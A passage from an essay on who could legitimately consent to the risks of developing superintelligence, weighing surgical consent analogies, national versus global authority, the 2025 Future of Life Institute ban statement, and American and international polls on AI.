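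Consent is the largest difference between surgery and launching superintelligence. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if surgery would add years to their life. Bostrom could answer that superintelligence can't be launched only for those who want it, and that waiting is also imposed on people who never agreed to it. Both points are true, so neither side can claim that its choice imposes nothing on others. But society can end a delay if it changes its mind, while it can't undo an extinction. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible, so this difference is a reason for caution and regular review, not for waiting indefinitely.

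### Who could authorise the risk?

Patients can agree to use the medical model, with a regulator checking what the developer tells them. A legislature could allow the coding model and decide who pays for the attacks, although some victims will live abroad.

No existing body has clear authority over the third risk. A company's board answers mainly to its shareholders. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out 96 per cent of those exposed. Rendall and colleagues describe a contest between Washington and Beijing as "a race that all humanity could lose", but the two countries contain about a fifth of humanity.

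The solid world majority that Häggström asks for would be far better than a decision by a few executives, but a majority can also treat a minority unfairly. If 60 per cent of people expected to receive the treatments, they could outvote the 40 per cent who would bear only the danger. Children and future generations couldn't vote. A fair vote would therefore also need to meet Hansson's condition, with the losing side guaranteed a share of the benefits.

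Agreement between governments is more practical, but the people exposed to the risk may have little influence over it. After the Castle Bravo fallout in 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground in 1963.

### The 2025 statement and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

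The two conditions address different problems. Scientists might agree that the danger is one in a thousand, but that wouldn't give them the right to impose it. The public might support a launch because it wrongly believes there is no danger. The statement doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus, which country's public counts, or who would enforce the ban. Critics can object that researchers may be unable to show that superintelligence is safe without first building something close to it.

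The institute, which campaigns for slower development, published a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. It found that a combined 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Five per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

Polls by organisations with less at stake found similar views. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing "too fast", and 8 per cent said "too slowly". In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered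 positive ones in all five.

The wording limits what we can conclude. People may say "too fast" because they are thinking of jobs or electricity bills. Someone who is "somewhat" concerned that AI "could" threaten survival may still want to build it. None of these questions involves weighing a stated risk against a stated benefit. A pollster could describe the third model as a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing your children or as a treatment that could give your parents five more years. Both descriptions would be accurate, but people would probably respond to them differently.

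Americans also can't speak for everyone else. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. A world vote might therefore favour speed more than an American one would, and people who cite American polls to justify a slowdown should be prepared for that.

A more general argument against government by poll is that most respondents haven't studied the subject, can change their minds within months, and don't have to answer for the consequences. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his hard work. A legislature can hear evidence, compare options and protect a minority in ways that a telephone survey can't. Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, who hear from experts before they vote, could make public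 opinion better informed.

These are good reasons not to let a poll decide whether to launch superintelligence. But a developer that says society has accepted the risk is making a factual claim about public opinion, and the American polls are evidence against it. If the developer replies that people are misinformed, it should be willing to explain the danger, publish its evidence and ask the public again before going ahead.
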